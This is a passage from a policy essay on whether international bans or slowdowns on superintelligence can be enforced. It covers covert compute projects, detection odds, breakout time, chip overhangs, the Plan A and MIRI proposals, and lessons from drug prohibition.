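| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Fairly high |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | High |

If training a dangerous model took 10²⁷ operations, inspectors would be in a good position to prevent it. The clusters they might miss would need decades to train the model, and those that could train it sooner would be hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. But better training methods would change this quickly. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If it fell tenfold a year, as some newer estimates suggest, that would happen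 in three years. At 10²⁴ operations, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could train the dangerous model in 12 days.

The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues say they aren't happy about restricting research, but they think limits on chips would fail without these restrictions.

### Too small and too slow

The usual objection to a treaty banning superintelligence is that somebody will cheat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that inspectors would miss some chips, but argues that a ban can still succeed if violators have too little computing power to build superintelligence before somebody finds and stops them.

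According to the institute's post, nobody knows how many chips would escape the treaty, but its guess is between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Some owners might hide chips before the treaty took effect, and others might combine gaming hardware. The number should fall over time as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

The top of this range is much more worrying than the bottom. A single project with 10,000 H100s would take three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, while one with 500,000 would take a little over three weeks. But the guess is for the total number of chips that escape, and 500,000 chips scattered among thousands of owners would be far less dangerous than 500,000 in one government bunker.

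The effect of slowing a violator down is easy to calculate. If authorities have a chance d of finding a covert project each year, it stays hidden for T years with probability

(1 − d)^T

If the annual chance of detection, d, is 30%, a project that needs two years has a 49% chance of finishing undetected. If a shortage of chips stretches the work to ten years, that chance falls to about 3%. With d = 10%, the figures are 81% and 35%. Limiting the number of chips a violator can get therefore helps even if inspectors get no better at finding projects.

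Nobody knows d, and history gives some reason for pessimism. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for seventeen years. A data centre should be easier to detect than a laboratory because it is larger and uses more power. But the calculation also assumes that somebody stops the project after discovering it, and in North Korea, discovery by inspectors only delayed the bomb.

The institute expects governments to be much tougher about AI. It argues that if leaders believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure they couldn't inspect, even at the risk of war. This may be true of leaders who firmly believe that, but a leader who thought the chance was 10% might hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

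### How much could a government hide?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a more detailed attempt to estimate covert projects. The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, and doesn't predict that they will. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The two countries let AI development continue within limits. They take control of new chips, track down existing ones and put almost all of them in licensed data centres that each side can audit, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the scenario. They then raise the permitted level of capability together until AI systems are about as able as the best human experts. They pause there in the mid-2030s and use those systems to work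 on alignment.

The scenario's team estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The team thinks there is an 80% chance that the true share lies in this range. It thinks a secret American project could divert a similar share, but has studied that case less.

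People discussing the plan give different figures for the size of a typical covert project. One co-author gives a median of roughly 0.5% of world compute. Readers have quoted a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents from the plan's supporting analysis, while another member of the team says one branch of the story assumes about 500,000. Alexander writes that 1.5% of all chips would stay hidden.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, or 0.1% to 1.4% of the total.

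| Figure | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in one branch of the story | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median given as a share | 1 million | 0.5% |
| Median quoted in chips | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Alexander's figure | 3 million | 1.5% |

Alexander's figure is probably the interval's upper end, rounded, which makes it a pessimistic case. The 500,000 is an assumption for one version of the story, not a median. The two medians would agree if the team calculated them from different totals, since 1.5 million is 0.5% of 300 million. A member of the team notes that the 1.5 million doesn't allow for the chance that somebody detects the project.

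These figures are all judgements by a few forecasters about a deal that doesn't exist. The institute's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents is similar as a share of the world's total. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the total was about 22 million at the end of 2025, so the institute's range would be 0.05% to 2.3% of it. The two groups know each other's work and rely on much of the same evidence, so the similarity isn't strong confirmation.

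Actual smuggling suggests that leakage could be higher. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken about 3% of the world's AI computing power to China by the end of 2025, twice the upper end of the Plan A interval. But they were evading much weaker controls, and inspectors with access to Chinese data centres could presumably find many of those chips.

### What a project with 0.5% could do

With 0.5% of the computing power in the scenario, a covert project would have about a million H100-equivalents. If it could use them all together, it could carry out 10²⁷ operations in 12 days, about 300 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

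A member of the Plan A team still expects covert projects to progress slowly, because about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing legal AI research and development, and a covert project would have about 1% as much computing power. This is a good reason to expect it to stay behind the legal developers. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the project could still be dangerous, because with a hundredth of the computing power it may only need longer to reach that level.

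How much longer the project takes depends on whether it can get other people's algorithms. Suppose a dangerous system requires 1,000 times more computing power than the project can use at the start, and the project can't get any more chips. It then has to make its training 1,000 times more efficient.

If researchers elsewhere improve efficiency threefold a year and all their methods leak, the project finishes in 6.3 years. If nothing leaks and its own scientists improve efficiency at a third of that pace, it takes about 19 years. With tenfold yearly progress elsewhere, the figures are three and nine years. In this simple model, keeping the algorithms secret triples the delay. It also gives inspectors more time. With d = 10% and threefold yearly progress elsewhere, the chance that the project finishes undetected falls from 51% to 14%.

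Despite this result, Plan A would publish most algorithms so that outside researchers, regulators and the public could check whether the legal systems are safe. To limit the harm from leaks, it would slow down algorithmic research and get most new capability from adding more monitored chips, which a covert project can't get from a leak.

One author estimated how much progress would still reach a covert project. He assumed that half of all progress would come from algorithms and data, and half from the computing power used to train the models. If all research were public, about 67% of the progress from algorithms and data would leak, as would about 10% of the progress from computing power, through stolen weights. Together, these are roughly 38% of all progress. Showing the research only to selected auditors and researchers, who could pass on safety information, would reduce the total to 24%.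 Keeping the research almost completely isolated would reduce the total to 7%, but regulators and the public would learn very little.

According to Alexander, the team calculates that even a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The simple model gives a range of 3 to 19 years, so the claim is plausible but depends heavily on how quickly methods improve.

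The author who estimated the leaks puts the overall risk from a covert project at around 20%, including cases in which the project gets close enough to overtaking the legal developers that governments have to abandon the plan. He also thinks it's possible that neither country will attempt a large covert project.

### Breakout time

Instead of cheating in secret, a government could leave the agreement openly and race to build superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Arms control specialists call the time this would take "breakout time." The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran kept that country's breakout time at about a year to give other governments time to respond.

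Some supporters of an AI pause want to use the same method, setting the permitted capability low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to get from there to a dangerous system. This leaves a margin for error, because a breakout time that experts estimate at three years might actually be one year.

The method is harder to apply to AI because AI systems can help build their successors. A model that writes good research code can speed up the development of the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. The last part of the work may therefore take much less time than the earlier parts.

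In a simple example, five equal steps separate a permitted model from a dangerous one. The first takes 12 months, and each new model doubles the speed of research, so the steps take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, for a breakout time of a little over 23 months. If negotiators allow the first step, the breakout time falls to about 11 months. Allowing the second as well reduces it to about five months, even though three of the five steps remain.

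This is an argument for stopping early, and perhaps for destroying the weights of some existing models. But a violator could still start from the best open-weight model, which has recently been about half a year behind the frontier.

Negotiators could also lengthen the breakout time by limiting hardware. Scher and colleagues would allow the treaty's executive council to limit yearly chip production, and they want chips concentrated in places where other countries could disable them. They considered dismantling existing chips and chip factories, which might take a country a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it because it would also end most legal uses of AI. Keeping the hardware makes the treaty easier to accept, but it leaves any member that withdraws with a large stock of chips. Under the draft, a withdrawing country would have to help neutralise that stock over 12 months, though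 a country planning to race would have little reason to comply.

### Research that needs few chips

A violator might avoid all of these limits by finding a method that needs far less computing power. This may be the most serious technical objection to a ban based on chips.

The institute admits that its limits on chips would do little to prevent such discoveries. It cites research on the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about two-thirds were developed with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Its chip controls would therefore restrict only about a third. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports from the same research that about half needed fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The research covers only two models, so the proportions could be different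 for others.

Others think that computing power limits research more than this suggests. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both claims could be right, because a team may discover a method on a few chips but get most of the benefit only when it trains a large model. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a team without many chips can't easily tell which of its ideas are worth pursuing.

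Under the draft treaty, anyone training a model with more than 10²² operations on monitored chips would have to submit the code, and inspectors would check that it used only approved methods. A covert team could still discover new methods on a few hidden chips, but it would also need hidden chips to test them at scale.

The other defence is to reduce the number of people doing the research. The institute guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. Scher informally estimates that criminalising the research would cut total effort to 1–10% of its previous level, because investors would leave and scientists would find other work. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it.

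Even at a third of the current rate, efficiency gains would matter after ten years. If efficiency now improves threefold a year, a decade at a third of that pace would improve it 39-fold, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could then do what takes about 620 chips today. If efficiency now improves tenfold a year, the 16 chips could do what takes about 34,000. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall well below one chip, which would mean monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

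A breakthrough could also come all at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone made training about seven times more efficient. One reader of Plan A raised a more extreme possibility. By some estimates, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as an H100 chip. These estimates vary enormously, but if they are about right, 16 H100s have the raw computing power of 16 brains, and we lack only the algorithms to use them that way.

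Critics of Plan A therefore want to stop researchers from sharing discoveries at all. The AI Futures Project replies that its plan already includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It is open to stricter rules if there is enough political support. Another participant warned that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run a superintelligence in secret, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't.

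AI that can do research by itself would make a covert project much easier to hide. Such a project now needs scarce human experts as well as chips, and any of the experts might reveal it. Scher writes that once AI systems can do the experts' work, chips are enough. He expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect.

### Reasons to cheat or stay out

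A ban gives some governments a stronger reason to break it, because a secret project can gain a larger lead when everyone else has stopped. The institute answers that a superintelligence would kill its makers too, so a government that understood the danger wouldn't want one.

That answer works only for governments that agree about the danger. When any one government can act alone, the most optimistic may decide for the rest. A president who thought his own scientists could control a superintelligence would want to build one even if others thought it suicidal. He might also build one because he suspected that a rival already was. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could end up weighing the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

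China also might not join. Plan A assumes that it would, because China is behind and a deal would prevent the United States from pulling further ahead. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders see their position this way, since China leads in batteries, robots, electricity generation and many other industries. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This is reasonable, but both governments must want a deal at the same time.

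The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that when only some countries join an agreement, the cautious ones slow down while the reckless ones continue. Under its proposal, members would offer outsiders access to their computing clusters for approved uses, and punish those that refused with sanctions and bans on their AI services. Members would also deny them chips and forbid their own citizens to help with banned research anywhere. If an outsider still made progress towards superintelligence, members would escalate to cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware.

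The most convincing part of the institute's proposal is the plan to deny chips to countries that don't join. If the United States, China and their allies all took part, no other country could make advanced AI chips for many years, and the chips that outsiders already had would age. The institute's historical examples are less reassuring. It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, but North Korea got the bomb anyway. The world has survived that, but the institute believes it wouldn't survive North Korea building a superintelligence.

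A reader of the institute's reply suggested that a Latin American drug cartel might evade the ban, since it would have plenty of money and might recruit researchers who had lost their jobs. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost a little over $300 million, which a large cartel could probably afford. The institute answered that governments would crack down on smuggling, that few people have the necessary skills and that most of them would refuse. It added that chips would stay valuable for legal work, so the ban would not leave a surplus for criminals to buy.

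The cartel would also face the usual handicaps of an illegal business, which a government can largely avoid, so a government is the more plausible violator.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could start work without any new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes foreign inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. This would show where the declared chips were, but it would be harder to check what they were used for. An outsider can't easily tell from a chip's power use whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

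*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build another data centre, trusted by both sides, that could check records of the work without revealing private data. Alexander expects similar technology to take one or two years. Scher and colleagues think secure controls built into the chips would take two to five years to develop, and more time to install. Until then, they propose that inspectors shut down any chips whose use can't be verified.

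None of this would help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about, which Scher considers the hardest problem. He lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ones for finding covert projects. Governments could offer informants money and asylum for their families. They could model the payments on those of the American financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent, because it lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice but none has ever done so. Scher remains uncertain how well governments could verify a ban on research.

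Verification also has to become more precise as the world's stock of chips grows. To rule out a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for about 97.7% of the chips that existed at the end of 2025. If the world had 200 million, they would have to account for 99.75%.

Even good evidence might not settle a dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts the problem with nuclear deterrence, where radar can warn a government of incoming missiles. No such signal exists for a dangerous AI project, so governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. The essay also criticises Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes before the two countries start destroying each other's data centres. The author who replied thought that letting governments handle each case as it arose would still be better than the present situation, and invited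 critics to suggest something better. That is a fair defence of the goal, but without a procedure, an ordinary disagreement is more likely to end the deal.

### How long would the deal last?

One member of the Plan A team estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening in its first ten years. His colleague, who gave the 20% estimate for covert projects, therefore considers the failure of the deal a bigger risk than cheating. The colleague thinks a failed deal would turn out slightly better than a covert project overtaking the deal, but not by enough to offset its higher likelihood.

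If the two risks were independent, the chance of avoiding both for ten years would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. They probably aren't, because discovering a covert project could end the deal.

The 50% estimate is hard to check because past agreements are consistent with almost any figure. Alexander notes that the American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The Iran agreement lasted barely two years. If the yearly risk were constant, a 50% chance of failure over ten years would mean about 7% a year and 29% over a five-year slowdown.

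The same author has also guessed the chance of a very good future under different policies. He gives 95% for a well-run, ten-year version of Plan A, 50% for a crude ten-year slowdown that only limits computing power, and 20% for no slowdown. The first two figures apply only if the slowdown lasts. If the crude version has a 50% chance of collapsing, and a collapse leaves the world where it would have been without a slowdown, the overall chance of a very good future is 35%, still well above 20%. Even a crude and unreliable ban would then be worth having, unless its collapse left the world worse off, for example because companies resumed the race with many more chips.

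## Can a partly enforced ban make matters worse?

Some critics expect a failed ban on superintelligence to leave the world worse off than no ban, and others argue that a partly enforced ban does harm while it is still in force. Most of these critics could accept that a ban would reduce prevalence, meaning the number of actors who can build or use a dangerous system. But they worry that it would also make the remaining actors more dangerous or everyone else less prepared.

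### When only the careful developers stop

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicted that if some Western countries paused AI development and others didn't, illegal laboratories would appear in the pausing countries and train their models on computers abroad. She also predicted that the researchers least worried about safety would join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely, and that governments outside the pause would invest more in AI while they had a chance to overtake the pausing countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a pause that doesn't bind the others hurts the safety-minded companies for no gain.

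Stopping careful developers doesn't by itself make the others more dangerous. If a ban stops eight careful developers and misses two reckless ones, the reckless two pose the same risk as before, and total risk falls slightly. The total rises only if the reckless developers gain something from the ban, such as staff, customers or the lead in AI development, or if the world loses something the careful ones were providing, such as defensive tools.

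The best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. If American companies paused development for a year and Chinese companies kept up their pace, China would end the year five months ahead. But Chinese developers get some of their speed from copying American models, and a pause would leave them with nothing new to copy. If that halved their pace, they would make six months of progress and still be one month behind. A two-year pause would put them ahead at either pace.

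Some of the other outcomes Belrose predicted look easier to prevent now than in 2023. The US rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres targeted Chinese companies, but a similar rule could stop an illegal American laboratory from renting advanced chips in Malaysia, though it would not affect researchers who emigrate.

In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a supporter of a national pause defended it as a stop-gap that would make stronger international rules possible. Belrose replied that nobody could assume those rules would follow, and asked whether the pause would be worse than none if they didn't. *We're not ready* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author would welcome a moratorium even with weak enforcement at home and no progress abroad, because it would show other countries how serious the threat is, but has very low confidence in this view. Belrose's question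 is fair, and it is hardest to answer for a permanent ban in one country, which gives up a lead for nothing definite in return.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

Belrose also worried about how a pause would end. Most pause proposals at the time restricted software and left chipmakers free to improve their products. She assumed that chips' performance per dollar would double every two and a half years, which amounts to a 16-fold increase over a ten-year pause. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, 1.49-fold a year, the increase would be about 54-fold. If a government lifted the pause all at once, developers could use this untapped computing power, called a hardware overhang, to train much more powerful models immediately. Researchers would then have little time to find and correct the models' faults.

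Technologies sometimes spread quickly because the hardware they need is already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which quickly became widely known because offices and homes already had computers, many of them with modems.

A government could lift the pause gradually instead. If it released a 54-fold overhang evenly over five years while chips kept improving, a developer with a constant budget could enlarge its training runs about 3.3-fold a year. Today they grow roughly fivefold a year, because developers spend 3.5 times as much each year on chips that are 1.49 times better. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to such a schedule. She expects the end of a pause to become a culture war issue, and pressure to lift it to grow as other countries catch up.

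Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American–Chinese slowdown, would deliberately accumulate chips. This would keep new capability out of the reach of covert projects and let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study it.

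By his reading of the plan, the world's AI computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If computing power grows C-fold, the speed-up is therefore

5^(log₁₀ C)

If the deal failed in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would happen 25 times as fast, in about two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, the explosion would happen 625 times as fast, in less than a day.

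One reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, take the same time however many chips a company has. If a tenth of the year's work is like this, that part always takes about 37 days, so the whole explosion would take 50 days in 2033 and 37 in 2040. Even with this limit, governments would have weeks to respond instead of a year.

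Davidson also expects more companies and countries to have enough chips for a very fast explosion. Anyone who broke the deal could immediately use forbidden algorithms that were already public. Each government would then have more reason to move first. China would be in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed into a race, because its share of the world's AI computing power would have risen from 8% to 20% by 2040, while the American share would have fallen from 80% to 35%.

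Plan A acknowledges this problem and proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose these chips and fall back on smaller reserves that would roughly restore the old balance.

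Davidson doubts that governments would actually destroy a violator's data centres. A violator might finish before anyone noticed or agreed on a response. He also finds the comparison with nuclear deterrence discouraging. Nuclear powers don't attack each other because they fear retaliation, and China likewise wouldn't destroy American data centres for fear of losing its own. Plan A requires governments to attack despite that fear. To stop a violator from rebuilding quickly, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully for looser export controls, with far less money at stake.

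This is a serious weakness, because the threat has to stay credible for a decade or more under leaders who didn't sign the deal. Davidson leans towards starting with the reverse policy, which would ban new chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. Governments could switch to building chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But algorithms leak more easily, and a commenter at Forethought thinks algorithmic progress would be less predictable and harder to govern. Davidson isn't sure which policy is safer and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

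Some American politicians want to restrict hardware too. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction, according to Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*. Leicht considers such moratoria a political mistake even if their supporters are right about the risks.

### Whether a failed slowdown is worse than none

How much a failed slowdown could hurt depends on how dangerous AI would have been without one. One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of a very good future at 20% without a slowdown and 50% with a crude one that lasts. On those figures, a crude slowdown with a 50% chance of collapsing would be worth trying even if every collapse ended in disaster, because the overall chance of a very good future would be 25%, still higher than 20%.

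An optimist could reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone puts the chance of a very good future at 80% with no slowdown, 90% with a slowdown that lasts and 50% if the slowdown collapses. With the same 50% risk of collapse, trying to slow down lowers the chance from 80% to 70%. Davidson similarly argues that speeding up an intelligence explosion adds little danger if it is already 99% likely to kill everyone, but that unused chips could raise the risk a lot if the default is 10%.

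Plan A is also more cautious than these estimates suggest. It argues that a slowdown that starts too early or is badly run could use up political support and a country's lead while chips accumulate. It still considers a crude slowdown probably better than nothing.

### Do bans make the banned thing stronger?

In 1986 the economist Richard Cowan proposed an "iron law" of drug prohibition, which holds that tougher enforcement makes drugs more potent. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) traces the dispute that followed. Alcohol shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose beer and whiskey both cost $1 a drink when legal, and a bottle holds one drink of beer or 16 of whiskey. If smuggling adds $8 to the cost of any bottle, beer costs $9 a drink and whiskey $1.50.

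Public health experts Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis applied the idea to opioids in 2017. They argued that crackdowns had pushed users from painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl, much as Prohibition had pushed drinkers from beer to spirits. Drug policy researchers Keith Humphreys and Jonathan Caulkins reject the idea. Humphreys points out that cannabis has become stronger where it is legal. Caulkins notes that smuggled fentanyl pills often weigh 120 mg but contain only about 2 mg of fentanyl, which would be odd if smugglers cared mainly about bulk.

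Price may explain the spread of fentanyl better than enforcement does. Miller (2019) found that sellers on darknet markets in 2014 charged 90% less for fentanyl than for an equivalent dose of heroin. Sellers would probably have wanted to switch to fentanyl even without police pressure, though heroin was expensive partly because it was illegal.

More recent evidence contradicts Cowan's version. American deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate of fentanyl deaths fell by over a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues argue that a disruption in supply could explain much of the fall. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that tighter Chinese controls on ingredients were the likely cause, and that fentanyl became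 weaker as well as scarcer. Humphreys and Caulkins co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent verdict on their dispute with Beletsky and Davis. In Cato Institute's *Overdose decline limits single cause explanations*, a critic of the drug war accepts that the disruption may have contributed but thinks the paper may give it too much weight.

A weaker version of the iron law of prohibition may still hold. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* (Tobias, Tu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it helps explain the long-term shift from heroin to fentanyl, while other factors move potency up and down in the short run.

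A ban can also push users towards a different and more harmful drug. Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, suggest that this happened after Britain outlawed the sale of new synthetic stimulants in 2016, because laboratories then detected cocaine in many more deaths. Their figures make this doubtful, because the number of such deaths grew faster before the ban, by about 24% a year between 2012 and 2015, than it did from 2015 to 2022, when it grew by about 20% a year.

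Cowan's mechanism hardly applies to AI models, because copying a powerful model is no riskier than copying a weak one. Limits on chips could have a similar effect, since they give developers a reason to get more capability out of each chip, and the methods those developers find may then spread. DeepSeek and Moonshot found ways to save computing power while chips were scarce. But American companies also have strong reasons to save computing power, so it is unclear how much the limits contributed.

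The design of penalties could matter more. The American superintelligence bill makes dissolution a penalty for companies that break it. A company that had already broken the ban would have little to lose by building an even more powerful system.

Illegal services also have less reason to install safeguards, since doing so won't make them legal. If a ban closed the AI services with good filters and left users with an unfiltered model from a message board, fewer people would use the technology but each use might do more harm.

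### Defences that nobody builds

A ban can create false assurance. If officials believe a dangerous capability is scarce, they may put off buying vaccines or securing hospital computers. Beletsky and Davis make this complaint about drug enforcement, which they say looks decisive but takes money from treatment and prevention.

If a ban cuts the number of actors by a share r, neglect cancels the benefit once it multiplies each remaining actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by

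1 / (1 − r)

Neglect would have to make the remaining systems 2.5 times as dangerous on average to cancel out a 60% cut in their number, and 10 times as dangerous to cancel out a 90% cut. It would therefore have to be severe to cancel out a large cut, but it could easily cancel out a small one.

There is little evidence on whether AI bans lead people to neglect other protections. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview seems to have had the opposite effect, since it prompted defenders to look for flaws. *We're not ready* similarly predicts that a moratorium would encourage protective measures. Neglect seems more likely if a government presents its ban as a permanent solution, and it will last longer if nobody measures how prevalent the banned systems are. In University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, researchers complain that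 weaker federal monitoring has made it hard to notice changes in the drug supply and respond in time.

Belrose fears a similar neglect of alignment. She argues that researchers make progress by testing their ideas on real models and correcting mistakes. A pause in 2023, she says, would have limited them to GPT-4, which in her view developers could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she writes, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and achieved little.

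Her objection has some force, especially against a long freeze, but a pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models than GPT-4. One of Plan A's authors similarly argues that a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer would have produced safety research that was mostly useless for today's models. This is one reason the plan lets capability rise under supervision.

### Favouritism

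A regulator that can't punish every violation has to choose whom to punish. If 100 firms are tempted to sell a forbidden system and each faces a 30% risk of a €35 million fine, the law might deter about 52 of them. If the regulator instead always pursues the same 30 firms, perhaps because they are foreign or have criticised the government, the same amount of enforcement deters only those 30. The other 70 face no risk of a fine and take customers from the firms that obey.

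Outsiders may be unable to tell favouritism from ordinary caution. According to Anthropic, the American government's order to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 gave no specific reasons, so they could not judge whether a competitor would have received the same order.

Critics also say that uneven enforcement weakens respect for law in general. This is plausible, because people and governments are more willing to comply when they expect others to, but it is hard to test. Police fail to solve many burglaries, yet the public still thinks burglary is wrong. The damage is probably greatest when large numbers of otherwise law-abiding people break a law openly, as they did under Prohibition. Very few people would be in a position to break a ban on training frontier models.

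### When the harm exceeds the benefit

A partly enforced ban does more good than harm if the harm it avoids by lowering prevalence exceeds the added danger from the actors who remain, plus the cost of enforcement and of the lawful uses it prevents. Let N₀ be the number of actors without the ban and N₁ the number with it. Let h₀ and h₁ be the average harm each does in the two cases, E the cost of enforcement and L the value of the lost lawful uses. The condition is

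(N₀ − N₁) × h₀ > N₁ × (h₁ − h₀) + E + L

The average harm can rise because the remaining actors have become more dangerous, or because the ban stopped the less dangerous actors first. The formula treats both cases the same way.

Suppose 1,000 people use a harmful AI tool, and each does $10,000 of harm a year. A ban cuts the number of users to 400, which avoids $6 million of harm if nothing else changes. Enforcement costs $1 million, and people lose lawful uses worth $2 million. Whether the ban makes matters worse depends on how much harm each of the remaining 400 users does.

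| Harm per remaining user | Harm avoided | Added danger | Enforcement and lost uses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $6 million | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |
| $15,000 | $6 million | $2 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| $20,000 | $6 million | $4 million | $3 million | −$1 million |

The ban does net harm if the remaining users each cause more than $17,500 of harm on average, even though it has cut the number of users by 60%. Better enforcement could make it worthwhile again. If only 200 users remained and the other costs stayed the same, the ban would have a net benefit of $3 million even at $20,000 of harm per user.

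When any one of many actors could cause a catastrophe and each is fairly likely to, stopping most of them may reduce the expected harm very little, so even small drawbacks of a ban can outweigh the benefit. Those drawbacks include any loss of privacy, though Scott Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) that critics exaggerate how intrusive tracking AI chips would be.

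### What the wording of a ban can change

A broad definition can limit the switch to substitutes. China banned a synthetic cannabinoid called 5F-ADB in 2018, and the number of British deaths in which laboratories found it fell from 50 that year to 5 the next, while detections of three newer compounds rose from 4 to 49. In May 2021 China banned whole chemical families of these drugs, and detections of all synthetic cannabinoids fell from 112 that year to 14 in 2022. Detections of ordinary cannabis hardly changed, so users don't seem to have switched to it.

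Rock and colleagues couldn't prove that the Chinese law caused the fall, and they have only one full year of data since the law. Still, British law already covered these drugs and had done little to stop new ones from replacing them. This suggests that a ban works better if it covers a whole class of products and applies where people make them. For AI, legislators could forbid a function, as the EU did with nudifiers, instead of listing particular models or apps. But banning too broad a class would prevent more lawful uses, which raises L in the formula.

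Legislators can also reduce several of the other harms:

- Penalties that rise with the capability of the system give a violator a reason to stop at a weaker one.
- An exemption for services with good safeguards, like the one in the EU's nudifier ban, keeps casual users away from unfiltered models.
- A limit on chip production during a pause, or a fixed schedule for lifting it, reduces the overhang.
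- Licences for safety research, and money for defences in the same law, make neglect less likely.
- Published enforcement priorities, written reasons and a right of appeal make favouritism easier to spot.

These provisions can fail too. A later legislature can cancel a schedule or cut the money for defences, and a licensing office can be slow. Belrose expected that government approval would delay safety research, much as drug regulation delays medicine.

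Careful wording helps least with countries that stay out of a ban. An American ban could be written to expire unless China adopted a similar one within a year. That would limit how much of its lead the United States gave up, but it couldn't make China agree. The text of Plan A also couldn't guarantee that a future president would destroy most of the country's industry to punish a violation.
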